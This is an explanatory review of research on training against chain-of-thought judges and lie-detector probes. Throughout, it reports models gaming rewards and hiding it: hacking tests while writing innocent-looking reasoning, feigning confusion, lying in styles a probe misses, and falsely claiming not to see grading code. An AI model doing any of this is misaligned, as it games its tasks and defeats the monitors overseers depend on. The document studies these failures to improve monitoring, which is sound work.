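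Indirect pressure is the hardest part of the rule to follow. When OpenAI's team fixed bugs that the judge had flagged, it removed the hacks that the model mentioned but left those it did not. A model trained in the repaired environments therefore has fewer chances to hack openly but just as many to hack covertly. Baker and colleagues describe this as a very slight evolutionary pressure and had found no evidence that it had any effect. Mowshowitz counts any use of the judge's findings that influences this or any later model as an instance of the technique. By that standard, a developer who acts on a detector's findings cannot avoid the technique completely, and Mowshowitz accepts that avoiding indirect pressure is really hard.

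The experiment supports part of the stricter rule by showing that pressure on reasoning can make a developer lose the ability to detect cheating. It did not test activation probes or a judge that changes during training. A model's activations may be harder or easier to change than its words. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI systems for deception, read the result as a warning about training against a fixed judge. Mowshowitz expected essentially the same outcome with a judge that the developers keep updating. Frequent retraining did help email providers, so this prediction needs its own experiment.

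Mowshowitz also suggested an explanation for the early improvement. Under a little pressure, the agent avoids being caught by not hacking, because that solution is easier to find, but under more pressure it learns to hack without being caught, which earns more reward. This fits the order of events in the experiment and agrees with the deterrence model, in which a disguise that would increase reward has no effect until the policy starts to produce it.

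Even a developer who never puts any pressure on a model's reasoning cannot rely on it completely. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic cautioned that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of its written reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training only on outputs can also make the reasoning look innocent.

### Reproductions on open models

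Baker and colleagues worked with OpenAI's internal models and infrastructure, which outsiders can't use. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduced obfuscated reasoning in open models, using a combined reward for the task and for passing a judge that reads the reasoning. One environment consists of short Python exercises from the Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP) collection, which the model can solve honestly. In the other, Largest Island, only hacking earns the task reward.

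In the Python exercises, the policy could have responded to the penalty by becoming honest, but it still learned to fool the judge. In Largest Island, an honest policy would receive no task reward, so the result shows only that the model can learn to disguise a hack when no alternative is rewarded.

The same study trained linear probes on the model's activations while it wrote its reasoning. The probes still had high recall after the policy had learned to fool the judge, so the activations contained information about the hack that no longer appeared in the written reasoning. This supports using probes as held-out detectors, but it does not show that a probe would keep its recall if the developer added its score to the reward.

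A further risk is that a model trained to disguise hacking on some tasks will also disguise it on others. Mitrani, sassanb and colleagues tested this in *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks*, using Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions, each with extra information that the model was supposed to ignore. In one set, the prompt leaked a grader's scores, which pointed to a wrong answer. In another, the user stated a belief, and agreeing with it earned the reward. The researchers trained the models on three of the sets and 800 ordinary questions, penalising them whenever an LLM judge found signs of hacking in their reasoning. They then tested the models on the fourth set and on medical questions in which the user held a dangerous false belief. They repeated this with each set held out in turn, using four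 random seeds.

On the training tasks, the models hacked at close to the maximum rate while the judge flagged almost none of their reasoning. In the clearest runs, the same happened on the held-out tasks. Some of the reasoning contained feigned confusion and reached the rewarded answer as if by guessing. Some was about irrelevant features of the question, and some looked like normal work but never mentioned the leaked information.

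The size of this effect is uncertain because the published curves show the clearest of the four runs rather than an average. Carry-over was also weaker when the researchers rewrote the held-out questions as ordinary prose, without the tags that had marked the extra information in training. In that test, the larger model showed carry-over on two of the four held-out sets. The reward also favored the answer that the extra information pointed to, so the models could not get full reward by ignoring it. The experiment therefore shows that concealment can spread to new tasks, but it provides little evidence about how often a penalty leads to concealment when honest work is also rewarded.

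### The same low score from honest work and from hacking

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on MBPP exercises in which the model sees one test and several others stay hidden. The usual hack is to hard-code the answer to the visible test. A model can decide to do this before doing any real reasoning, so deciding early might be a sign of hacking. They tried a detector that looks for early decisions rather than incriminating words.

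To measure how early the policy settles on an answer, the method cuts off its reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. At each point, a frozen copy of the current policy immediately writes four answers, and the method counts how many match the policy's final answer. Many matches at the early points mean that the policy had settled on its answer from the start. Rollouts that settle earlier than the average for their group of eight receive a penalty. A version that uses less compute makes a single cut at 25%.

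Both versions did reasonably well on stored rollouts. Given one hack and one honest rollout, the five-cut detector ranked the hack as more suspicious 75% of the time, the single-cut detector 73%, and an activation probe 78%. An LLM judge scored 51%, hardly better than guessing, so the researchers didn't train against it. They trained three runs with each of the other detectors, changing only the random seed between runs, and measured hacking as the share of final rollouts that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

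| Detector in the reward | Hacking rate at the end of each run | Typical detector score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | No detector |
| Five cuts | 16%, 88% and 94% | 0 |
| One cut | 9%, 13% and 93% | 0 |
| Activation probe | 95% to 97% in all three | Almost 0 |

The median score was zero in all six runs with the cut-based detectors, whether the policy hacked in 9% or 94% of its rollouts. The average score was no more informative, since among the single-cut runs it was lowest in the one that hacked most. Policies that hacked had learned to begin with generic planning and filler, which moved the decision past the early cuts without changing the final answer.

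The differences between seeds matter for Baker and colleagues' comparison of two agents, since one run with a penalty may be a poor predictor of the next. But three runs per detector are too few to rank the detectors. Zhou and Tao don't claim that the penalty controlled hacking in the three runs that had less of it. Hacking had not taken over in those runs by step 120, when training ended, but it might have done so later. They also used very weak KL regularisation, a setting in which earlier experiments had often produced evasion.

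The probe failed because the training software read its score at a different position from the one used in testing. The researchers had tested the probe on stored rollouts, reading its score at the end of the model's code, and it had passed. During training, the software instead added a question asking whether the model had responded truthfully, filled in the answer "Yes", and read the score there. At that position the score was almost zero from the first recorded step, before the policy could have learned to evade the probe. The penalty therefore had almost no effect, and all three runs ended in hacking that the probe never flagged.

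## Lie detectors in training that produced honest or evasive models, May 2025

Baker and colleagues' judge read a model's written reasoning. Two months later, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied training influenced by an activation probe instead, changing one training condition at a time. Some of the resulting models lied almost constantly in ways the probe missed, while others lied less than the model they started from.

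### A probe that only affects the labels

Developers often train chat models on people's preferences between pairs of responses. A labeler who can't check the facts may prefer a pleasant lie, and an expert who can costs more. Cundy and Gleave studied a compromise they call Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD). A probe scores every response in the dataset, and only the ones it flags go to the expert.

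The DolusChat dataset contains about 65,000 examples written by language models. Each has background facts for an AI assistant, a user's question, and two responses, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an internal log shows that a company's app recommended age-inappropriate content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

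The probe is a logistic regression on the original model's middle-layer activations at the end of the response. The researchers used 5% of the data, with true labels, to train it and set its threshold. They kept another 5% for the final test and used the remaining 58,500 pairs for preference training. On those pairs, the probe caught about 70% of lies at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and about 90% at a rate of 1%. To catch more than 99%, it had to flag over 10% of truthful responses.

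A formula stood in for the human labelers. It gives each response a reward, then picks the preferred response at random, with

P(lie preferred) = exp(R_lie) ÷ (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

| Response | Reward | Chance that the label prefers it to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected lie | +2 | 73% |
| Truthful response | +1 | |
| Detected lie | −1 | 12% |

Cundy and Gleave give the last figure as 5%, but this looks like a slip, since their rewards imply 12%. A 5% chance would require a reward of about −2 for a detected lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a 2026 follow-up by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, uses the same rewards and gives 12%.

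Most runs used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model already trained as an assistant. The researchers first fine-tuned it on the preferred responses to get a reference model. They also trained a reward model to predict the preferences, then used GRPO to train a policy to score highly on the reward model, with KL regularization towards the reference model. They did not use the probe after the labeling.

In OpenAI's experiment, the judge scored every new rollout, so training directly reinforced whatever the judge missed. In this experiment, the reward model has to infer from labeled pairs which new lies the probe would have missed. It can do this only if the dataset contains enough undetected lies and they have something in common. The probe also scores existing text using the original model's activations, so changes in the policy's own activations don't affect the scores. This removes the incentive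 for representation evasion, but not for semantic evasion. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, later put a probe directly into the reward, which removes this protection.

### Recall and exploration

The researchers varied the probe's recall by moving its threshold. They also compared GRPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO trains on stored responses (off-policy), while GRPO trains on responses the policy has just written (on-policy), here eight per prompt. The researchers then used GPT-4o to judge whether the trained models' responses to new prompts were deceptive.

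| Training | Probe's recall | Share of responses that are lies |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With a sensitive probe, GRPO made the model more honest than it had been before training. With a less sensitive one, it produced a model that lied on nearly every question, and most of those lies scored below the threshold used in training. The outcome changes abruptly as the probe's recall falls. Cundy and Gleave give different figures for where this happens (about 60%, 70% or 75%) and report lying rates above 85% below that point.

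DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic levels of recall, and its deception rate rose gradually as recall fell. A model that copied the overall mixture of labels would behave in roughly this way. If the probe's recall is r, the lie is labeled as the preferred response in a fraction 0.73 − 0.61r of pairs, or 23% at a recall of 82%. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO could learn how often the preferred response was a lie but, with just one pair per question, largely failed to learn which lies the probe would miss.

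Developers may be reluctant to give up exploration, because on-policy methods usually produce better models. DolusChat doesn't measure how useful a response is, so the experiment can't show how much quality a developer would lose by choosing DPO.

The policy trained at 57% recall had learned to tell lies that scored only slightly below the probe's threshold. Many of these lies still scored well above typical truthful responses, so lowering the threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms. This wouldn't have worked as well on the DPO model, whose truthful responses also had raised scores.

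### Why a recall above one third was not enough

The deterrence condition predicts a much lower turning point. If every lie has the same chance r of detection, the average reward for lying is

2·(1 − r) − 1·r = 2 − 3r

A truthful response always earns 1, because the expert corrects false alarms. Telling the truth therefore earns more on average than lying whenever the detector's recall, r, is above one third. At 57% recall, a lie earns only 0.29 on average, yet GRPO produced a policy that lied 93% of the time.

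The calculation would hold if an expert checked responses at random, since no choice of wording would then make a lie less likely to be caught. But random checks need more labels to catch as many lies. Cundy and Gleave consider a dataset in which 10% of 120,000 responses are lies, and a probe, trained on only 300 lies, with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate. SOLiD would need 18,000 expert labels, including those used to find the 300 lies. The same number of random checks would cover 15% of responses, and by their formula the expected reward for a lie would still be 1.55. With the probe it would be −0.4, provided that the policy didn't learn which lies the probe misses.

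The probe's errors follow a pattern. When Cundy and Gleave reworded one lie, the probe scored it above 0.999 in Russian and in rhyme, but 0.07 in the vocabulary typical of truthful responses. Of three answers a GRPO policy gave to the same question, one that mixed truth with falsehood scored about 0.000002, an evasive one about 0.0006, and a direct lie about 0.12.

The average recall is therefore misleading, as it is for disguised hacks in the deterrence model. A lie in a style that the probe catches only 10% of the time has an expected reward of 1.7, well above the reward for a truthful answer, and GRPO can find such a style by trying several responses to each question.

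High overall recall limits how common a profitable style of lying can be in the data, though it can't rule one out. Styles with a recall below one third can make up at most 45% of lies when overall recall is 70%, and at most 7.5% when it is 95%. Higher recall also leaves the reward model fewer undetected lies to learn from. The 58,500 training pairs contain about 17,500 undetected lies at 70% recall and about 2,900 at 95%.

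To test whether a more accurate reward model would lead to more lying, Cundy and Gleave trained a second one directly on the rewards instead of the noisier preferences. With this reward model, GRPO policies became honest only when the probe's recall was above about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary one. A reward model that learns more from the same data can therefore make policies less honest, because it predicts more accurately which lies the probe will miss.

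They also measured how many undetected lies the second reward model correctly recognized as undetected:

| Probe's recall | Undetected lies that the reward model recognizes |
|---|---|
| About 60% | About 70% |
| 70% | About 55% |
| 88% | About 35% |
| Close to 100% | Close to 0% |

The policy's lying rate changed much more sharply than this, jumping from about 25% to about 90% between 88% and 70% recall. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's improvement can account for the whole jump.

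A threshold effect may explain some of it. If the reward model assigns a lie a probability p of going undetected, the lie's expected reward is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which exceeds the truth's reward of 1 when p is above two thirds. GRPO needs only one style of lie above that threshold, so a modest gain in the reward model's knowledge could make lying score higher than honesty.

### How KL regularisation kept some policies honest

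When the lie detector's recall was about 70%, deception depended strongly on the KL regularisation weight, β. With β below 0.05, about 90% of the GRPO policy's responses were undetected lies, and deception fell as β increased. Very weak regularisation also damaged the writing, and at β = 0.001 every response followed the same template. At a recall of about 90%, β had much less effect on GRPO, and DPO's deception rate stayed below 10% at every setting.

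The formula for the optimal policy under KL regularisation gives an idea of how strong the term has to be. Suppose the reference model lies 22% of the time, the probe catches 70% of those lies, and the reward model has learned the intended rewards perfectly. The best policy would then respond like this:

| β | Truthful | Undetected lies | Detected lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 78% | 7% | 15% |
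| 1 | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 38% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 7% | 93% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% |

At β = 0.1, the setting used in the main experiments, the optimal policy would lie more than 99% of the time even if the probe caught 95% of lies, but the actual policy lied in only 8% of its responses. KL regularisation alone therefore can't explain the honest result at high recall. More likely, as Cundy and Gleave also suggest, the reward model's training data contained too few undetected lies for it to learn to favor them. A larger dataset or a more capable reward model could remove this protection against lying.

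KL regularisation also preserves the reference model's behaviour, honest or not. Across the follow-up's experiments, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that two things predicted how much undetected deception a policy ended up with: how strongly the reward model preferred undetected lies, and how often the reference model already told them. The two had similar effects in most comparisons. This evidence is correlational because the researchers didn't vary them independently.

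Cundy and Gleave doubted that such strong regularisation would be practical for developers of frontier reasoning models. Wong and colleagues, for instance, used β = 0.001 in their coding runs.

### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Cundy and Gleave found no clear effect of size among GRPO policies with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. All three became mostly honest when recall was above 90%. Larger models could help the developer because their activations separate truth from lies more cleanly, but they could also make better reward models that learn the probe's weaknesses from fewer examples.

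Hollinsworth and colleagues extended the experiment to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters, adjusting β during training to keep the KL divergence near 0.15. At 99% recall, undetected lies fell from 34% of responses for the smallest model (one billion parameters) to 14% for the largest. The trend was reliable only at a recall of 80% or more. It is partly explained by the larger models being more honest to begin with. The smallest original models deceived in around 80% of responses and the largest in fewer than 20%.

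Training the probe on the wrong data was a bigger practical problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that, at 90% recall, a probe trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest responses for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. When they trained the probe on MASK, a smaller dataset of prompts that pressure a model to lie, these rates rose to 3.7% for Llama and to between 43% and 67% for Qwen. A probe trained on text from other models also did badly on a model's own writing. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it flagged more than half of truthful responses at high recall.

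Under SOLiD, these false alarms waste the expert's time but don't penalise honesty. A cheaper version, SOLiD-Defer, has no expert at this stage and gives every flagged response −1. With a false positive rate of f, a truthful response is then worth 1 − 2f, and the condition for honesty under random errors becomes

r > (1 + 2f) ÷ 3

This requires a recall of 34% if the probe flags 1% of truthful responses, and 67% if it flags half of them. In Cundy and Gleave's first tests of SOLiD-Defer, deception rose again when recall went above 90%, where the probe often flags truthful responses too. They suggest that penalising some truthful responses gives the reward model extra information about what triggers the probe.

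Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see this reversal. Their SOLiD-Defer policies ended with roughly 10% to 20% undetected deception at a recall of 90% or more, about the same as with an expert. Deception was no worse than under standard SOLiD even when they used a MASK-trained probe that flagged up to half of truthful responses. Cundy and Gleave's reversal came from preliminary runs, one of which produced a much more deceptive policy than the others, so it may have been due to chance.

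### What counted as a lie

Cundy and Gleave define a deceptive response as one that the earlier conversation directly contradicts. This definition leaves out many ways to mislead someone, such as admitting a minor problem to draw attention away from a serious one. GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' in 91 of 100 cases, but both used this narrow definition.

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared that judge with a stricter one that also counts the omission of important details. The measured deception rate rose from 23.5% to 30% for the original 8-billion-parameter model, and from 39% to 47% for a reference model from a run at 70% recall. A person who labeled the disputed responses without seeing either verdict agreed more often with the stricter judge. The gap was widest for the trained policy, which often left out part of the truth. The curves kept the same overall shape, so the comparisons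 between training conditions probably hold, but the 2025 deception rates are likely too low.

Honesty was also easier to achieve because the starting models' developers had already trained them to be honest. The original 8-billion-parameter model lied mostly when the prompt described it as compromised and forced to lie, or when the lie was harmless. KL regularisation towards a less honest model would offer less protection against lying. Telling the truth also required little skill, since the prompt contained the facts. A coding model, by contrast, may hack because it can't solve the problem, and a detector can't teach it how.

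The simulated labelers were much simpler than real ones. They always compared one truthful response with one lie, and their preferences depended only on which response was the lie and whether the probe had flagged it. Real labelers also compare two honest answers of different quality, or two flawed ones, and may disagree with each other. It's unclear whether this variation would keep the reward model from learning which lies the probe misses or just weaken the incentive to be honest.

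Every lie in DolusChat contradicts something in the prompt, so a language model that reads the conversation could catch it without a probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect probes to have a greater advantage when the deception depends on information that the language model can't see, but neither study trained a model in that setting.

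## Penalties on outputs that also change the reasoning, July 2025 to 2026

Marks, Drori and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* that penalizing a model's output can also change its reasoning. When they penalized a model for mentioning its cheating in its output, the model also mentioned it less in its reasoning, even though the reward did not depend on the reasoning. They called this effect feedback spillover. Because of it, a natural compromise after OpenAI's experiment with penalizing flagged reasoning can fail. That compromise is to penalize only the output and have a judge with no influence on the reward read the reasoning as a held-out detector.

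### How a penalty on the output reaches the reasoning

The same team's later paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025), separates two causes. A rollout consists of reasoning z followed by an output o. If the output earns a penalty P, training changes the model's weights, in simplified form, by an amount proportional to

−P(o) × [∇ log π(z | prompt) + ∇ log π(o | prompt, z)]

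Each ∇ term is the change in the weights that would make that piece of text more likely. P depends only on the output, but it multiplies both terms.

The first term causes conditional spillover. Reasoning comes before the output and influences it, so training also reinforces reasoning that tends to lead to innocent outputs. Suppose every rollout copies the answer from a grading script and earns 1 point, but loses 1 point if the output mentions the script. Half of the rollouts discuss the script in their reasoning.

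| Reasoning | Outputs that mention the script | Average reward | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discusses the script | 80% | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Doesn't discuss it | 20% | 0.8 | +0.3 |

Training makes the silent reasoning more common, even though the penalty doesn't depend on the reasoning. This pressure lasts only while the reasoning predicts whether the output will mention the script. If the model learned to keep the script out of its output regardless of its reasoning, both kinds of rollout would earn 1 point, but the open reasoning might already be rare by then.

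The second term causes parametric spillover. The same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so an update that makes a phrase less likely in the output can also make it less likely in the reasoning.

Drori and colleagues address each cause separately. Against parametric spillover, they use one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output, a method they call "mind & face" and adapt from a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo. Against conditional spillover, they use reward targeting, which deletes the first term so that the output penalty affects only the output tokens. The task reward still trains the reasoning. In the example, both kinds of reasoning would then earn 1 point, so training would not favor either. Separate models alone would not achieve this, because the penalty on the second model's output would still lower the reward for the first model's reasoning.

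### What happened in three environments

The July experiments used Qwen3-4B and the Largest Island puzzle, which asks for the size of the largest connected group of 1s in a grid. The researchers added a random number to the correct answer, so the model could succeed only by reading the answer from the grading script or changing the script. When they penalized the phrase "ground truth" in the output, the phrase almost disappeared from the reasoning too. The model still read the answer from a variable with that name and did just as well on the task.

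Tomek Korbak commented on the note that training may have just made one word less likely everywhere, which wouldn't work for more complicated kinds of concealment. The researchers had also tried an LLM judge that read the model's explanation of each command, but not the command itself. With this penalty, the model often claimed it couldn't see the grading code in the same turn that it read the code, and its reasoning again mentioned reading the code less.

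Drori and colleagues extended this to three environments, with ten runs for each condition:

| Environment | What the output penalty targets | Change in the reasoning | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with a grading script (Qwen3-8B) | The word "verifier", or talk of reading the script | Fewer mentions of reading the script | No spillover, and reward stays high |
| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial (Qwen-14B) | The fully expanded derivative | The expanded derivative disappears | Most of it returns, at the same reward |
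| Questions with a hint that gives the answer (Qwen3-4B) | Mentions of the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the model still uses the hint | Mentions return, but reward falls close to 0 |

In the third environment, each remedy alone also kept the hint visible in the reasoning and lowered the reward, though by less. The reward is the sum of the task score and the output penalty, so a total near 0 could come from wrong answers or from right answers that still mention the hint. In either case, a developer would lose much of what the training was meant to achieve.

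The second environment shows a large change in how the model reasons, not obfuscation. A reader of the team's summary of the paper objected that the unwanted behavior there is writing out the expanded derivative, so if the expansion is missing from the reasoning, the behavior has stopped. The model had seen examples of a method that avoids the expansion and could have switched to it. The researchers agreed with the objection and regretted that the paper's title could confuse readers on this point.

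### Rohin Shah's caveats

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, listed several reservations below the July note. The hack took little or no reasoning, there was only one hacking task, and hacking was the only way to earn the task reward. The researchers had also designed the judge's reward to cause obfuscation, since they had removed the incriminating command from what the judge read. Shah also wasn't alarmed by the size of the effect. The judge's score for incriminating reasoning fell from about 0.32 to about 0.13, while the pass rate fell by 11 percentage points, which might mean that such rewards are not competitive.

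Luke Marks accepted the caveats but doubted the last inference. In a run four times as long, the score fell to 0.05 and the pass rate was 87%, compared with an average of 82.6% in the shorter runs. The drop in performance may therefore have been temporary, although this was a single run. Marks added that the word penalties had worked on the first attempt, while the judge had needed a few different prompts.

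Shah's point about the hidden command matters most for reward hacking detectors. These experiments penalized admitting the hack but not the hack itself. A detector that reads the submitted code, as in the run_tests() experiments, can reduce the reward for the hack itself. The script and hint environments also gave almost no reward for honest work, as did some of the earlier reproductions on open models. But the results show that a developer can't assume training has left the reasoning unaffected, and so usable as a held-out detector, just because no judge in the reward has read it.

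Drori and colleagues say their results are compatible with earlier findings that models struggle to hide reasoning they need to write down. Their models mostly left out things they didn't have to write, or described a method they hadn't used. However, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports the first cases in which a judge missed what had influenced an answer even though the model needed its written reasoning to reach that answer.

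### Uninformative reasoning without a detector

Reasoning can stop revealing hacks even if the developer penalizes nothing. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models on rewards that contradicted the models' instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and training rewarded exceeding it. In another, the model compared two responses that people liked equally, and training rewarded favoring the one written by Google's Gemini. The third task rewarded programs that passed some but not all of the tests. The trained models hacked in 87% of rollouts on average, compared with 5% for control models trained on the correct reward. A judge reading the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks.

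The models mostly reasoned about what the prompt asked for. Some planned how to stay within the word limit and then wrote three times as much. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Replacing a weak judge with a much stronger one helped only a little, because the reasoning contained no plan for it to find. Average monitorability remained low even when the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt, so the contradiction between prompt and reward wasn't essential to the effect.

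These rewards are harsher than most real loopholes. The coding reward gave no credit for a program that passed every test, so the policy had to write faulty code to earn anything. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) used rewards that honest work can also earn. In its math environment, the grader accepts the correct answer but also any negative number. In another environment, the model translates mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, and the grader checks only that the result compiles, so a statement with no real content can pass.

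With no penalty, 99% of math rollouts ended as hacks, and the judge classified only 32% of rollouts correctly, so it caught at most about a third of the hacks. In Lean, by the same calculation, it caught less than a fifth. The models wrote plausible reasoning with correct intermediate steps, then gave an output that used the loophole. Penalizing flagged reasoning lowered the judge's accuracy to 6% in math and below 1% in Lean.

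### Rewards that are aligned, orthogonal or in conflict

Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, ask when developers can safely optimize reasoning. They classify cases by how a reward on the reasoning relates to the reward on the output. Yan and Hewitt cite their work as evidence that reasoning can become obfuscated when the two rewards conflict. An example of each case shows the idea:

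| Relation | Reward on the output | Reward on the reasoning | How the policy can earn both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | The program passes thorough tests | The reasoning works out a general solution | By planning the program it then writes |
| Orthogonal | The program passes thorough tests | The reasoning is in English | By changing the language and nothing else |
| In conflict | The answer to an equation is correct | A judge reading the reasoning expects a wrong answer | By hiding or disguising how it got the answer |

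In Anwar and colleagues' experiment (last row), a model with three billion parameters learned to do some reasoning steps internally instead of writing them out. The conflict led to concealment, as the classification would suggest. The judge then rejected almost all of the model's reasoning, but the model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to almost 60%, because it often got the unwritten steps wrong.

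Orthogonal rewards are harder to recognize in advance. A penalty on long reasoning may look orthogonal, even though Baker and colleagues warned that it could make models harder to monitor. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) trained models on math reasoning rewritten in different styles. The models then disclosed less in their reasoning on other tasks, although the training contained nothing about concealment or judges.

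A penalty on reasoning about reward hacks can be compatible with the task reward on some problems and in conflict with it on others. The two are compatible if the policy can solve the problem, because a single honest rollout then earns the task reward and avoids the penalty, but they conflict if only a hack can pass. As the policy becomes more capable, the conflict disappears on some problems. The same distinction applies to an output penalty that spills over into the reasoning, because conditional spillover acts like an unintended reward on the reasoning. In Largest Island, that unintended reward conflicted with the task reward by construction.

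A policy can still be dishonest when the two rewards are compatible, because a concealed hack can also earn both. Anwar and colleagues found this on the MBPP exercises, using two visible tests and one hidden test. The original model solved about 68% of the exercises in one attempt. The researchers trained it briefly on examples of hacks, then used reinforcement learning with a penalty on flagged reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the model hacked less for about 400 steps, then learned to hack while giving reasoning that looked innocent. By the end, 72% of its answers were hacks and 25% were real solutions. As with other penalties, the result also depends on which way of earning the reward is easiest to learn.

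A better judge can change the easiest way to avoid the penalty. In the math environment, the researchers gave a different judge a prompt that described the loophole and what counted as evidence of its use. The model then stayed mostly honest in two of three penalized runs, but in the third it hacked on nearly every problem and the judge's accuracy collapsed.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

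In all these failures, the reasoning and the output drift apart. Anwar and colleagues try to prevent this by rewarding mutual information, a measure of how much the reasoning tells us about the output beyond what the prompt already does. They estimate it from the rollouts that GRPO generates for the same prompt:

score = log P(output | its own reasoning) − log (average P(output | each reasoning in the group))

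In a group of four rollouts, an output might have a probability of 50% after its own reasoning and 1% after the reasoning in each of the other three. The average is then 13.25%, and the score is log(0.5 ÷ 0.1325) ≈ 1.33. If a hack follows innocent reasoning and has a probability of 10% after any of the four, its score is 0, because its own reasoning makes it no more likely than the others do. The actual reward divides the score by the output's length, rescales it and caps it. Computing the reward requires no labels for what counts as a hack.

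The researchers add this to the task reward and the penalty on flagged reasoning. A hack with open reasoning can earn the information reward but triggers the judge, while a hack with innocent reasoning avoids the judge but earns little for information. An honest solution with informative reasoning does well on both. The results at the end of training were:

| Environment | Reward | Hacks | Real successes | Judge's accuracy |
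|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python exercises | Task only | 96% | 3% | 92% |
| | Task and judge | 72% | 25% | 28% |
| | Task, judge and information | 12% | 71% | 89% |
| Math | Task only | 99% | 0.6% | 32% |
| | Task and judge | 97% | 1.4% | 6% |
| | Task, judge and information | 1.3% | 19% | 94% |
| Lean | Task only | 85% | 14% | 16% |
| | Task and judge | 98% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| | Task, judge and information | 26% | 23% | 51% |

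The fall in hacking is the most convincing result. The judge's accuracy is less informative than it looks, because it depends on how common hacks are. Once hacks make up 1.3% of math rollouts, a judge that approved everything would be right about 99% of the time, more often than the actual judge. More direct evidence comes from a second language model, which rated how completely the reasoning covers the steps to the answer on a scale from 0 to 4. In the Python exercises, the rating was 0.8 with the task reward alone, 1.7 with the judge added, and 2.6 with the information reward added as well. In math, the information reward hardly changed the rating.

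A policy could raise the score without becoming easier to monitor, for example by copying its output into its reasoning. In Lean, 53% of reasoning traces contained the whole output verbatim, compared with none after training on a reward that also checked the meaning. But deleting the copied text barely changed the judge's accuracy, and the model often seemed to be writing drafts it could revise. The researchers also told a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of its reasoning traces that stated the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%, but the score rose only modestly. Explicit attempts to exploit the grader appeared in about 1% of rollouts.

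A more serious weakness is that the score uses the policy's own probabilities, so reasoning that only the policy can interpret also counts as informative. The equation task rewarded such reasoning. When the researchers added the information reward there, one of five runs stopped fooling the judge, three hid some of their work or included mistakes that the model then ignored, and one developed reasoning that the judge couldn't decode. That run had by far the highest information score, but it failed at the equations. A model better at reasoning in a private code might avoid this failure. Using the judge's probabilities instead of the policy's could fix the weakness in the score, though the researchers expect this to make estimation and training harder.

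The information reward also needs tuning. For a policy with three billion parameters, setting the cap on this reward too low did not stop the hacking, and setting it too high led to degenerate answers.

### Making reasoning readable again

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate stage of training to restore readable reasoning. The reward in this stage doesn't include a judge, so the policy has no particular judge to evade. The stage applies the information reward only to reasoning tokens and concentrates on the least informative rollouts. A separate term, applied only to output tokens, limits how far the output that follows a given piece of reasoning can move from what the original policy would have written. This discourages the policy from giving old words new private meanings.

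The researchers started from a policy that had learned to hack the Python exercises while fooling a judge:

| Policy | Hacks | Real solutions | Judge's recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 86% | 11% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward only | 11% | 21% | 55% | 20% |
| Information reward and limit on outputs | 27% | 49% | 37% | 3.9% |

With the information reward alone, about two thirds of rollouts were neither hacks nor real solutions, which looks like the collapse into useless answers that large penalties can cause. The limit on outputs prevented most of this. The judge still missed 63% of the remaining hacks, but hacks were rarer, so undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all rollouts to about 17%.

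The same method partly restored reasoning that a length penalty had shortened. On a set of difficult science questions, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24%.

Yan and Hewitt restore readability by telling the model what its reward seems to favor. After a first training run, they show a language model some rollouts with their rewards and ask it for eight descriptions of the reward. They keep the description that most raises the original model's reward when added to the prompt. In one case, the description was that the reward favored responses by Gemini regardless of quality, which was correct. They then train the original model again with the description in half of the prompts, but update it as if the description had not been there, so that it learns to state the goal without being given the description.

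The method made hacking easier to detect but did little to stop it. The judge's recall rose from 18% to 85%, while the hacking rate fell only from 87% to 79%. The description itself may be more useful to a developer, because it can reveal the flaw in the reward before the second run begins. The method also caused some false alarms, because control models trained on the correct reward learned to talk about that reward too, and the judge sometimes flagged this as hacking.

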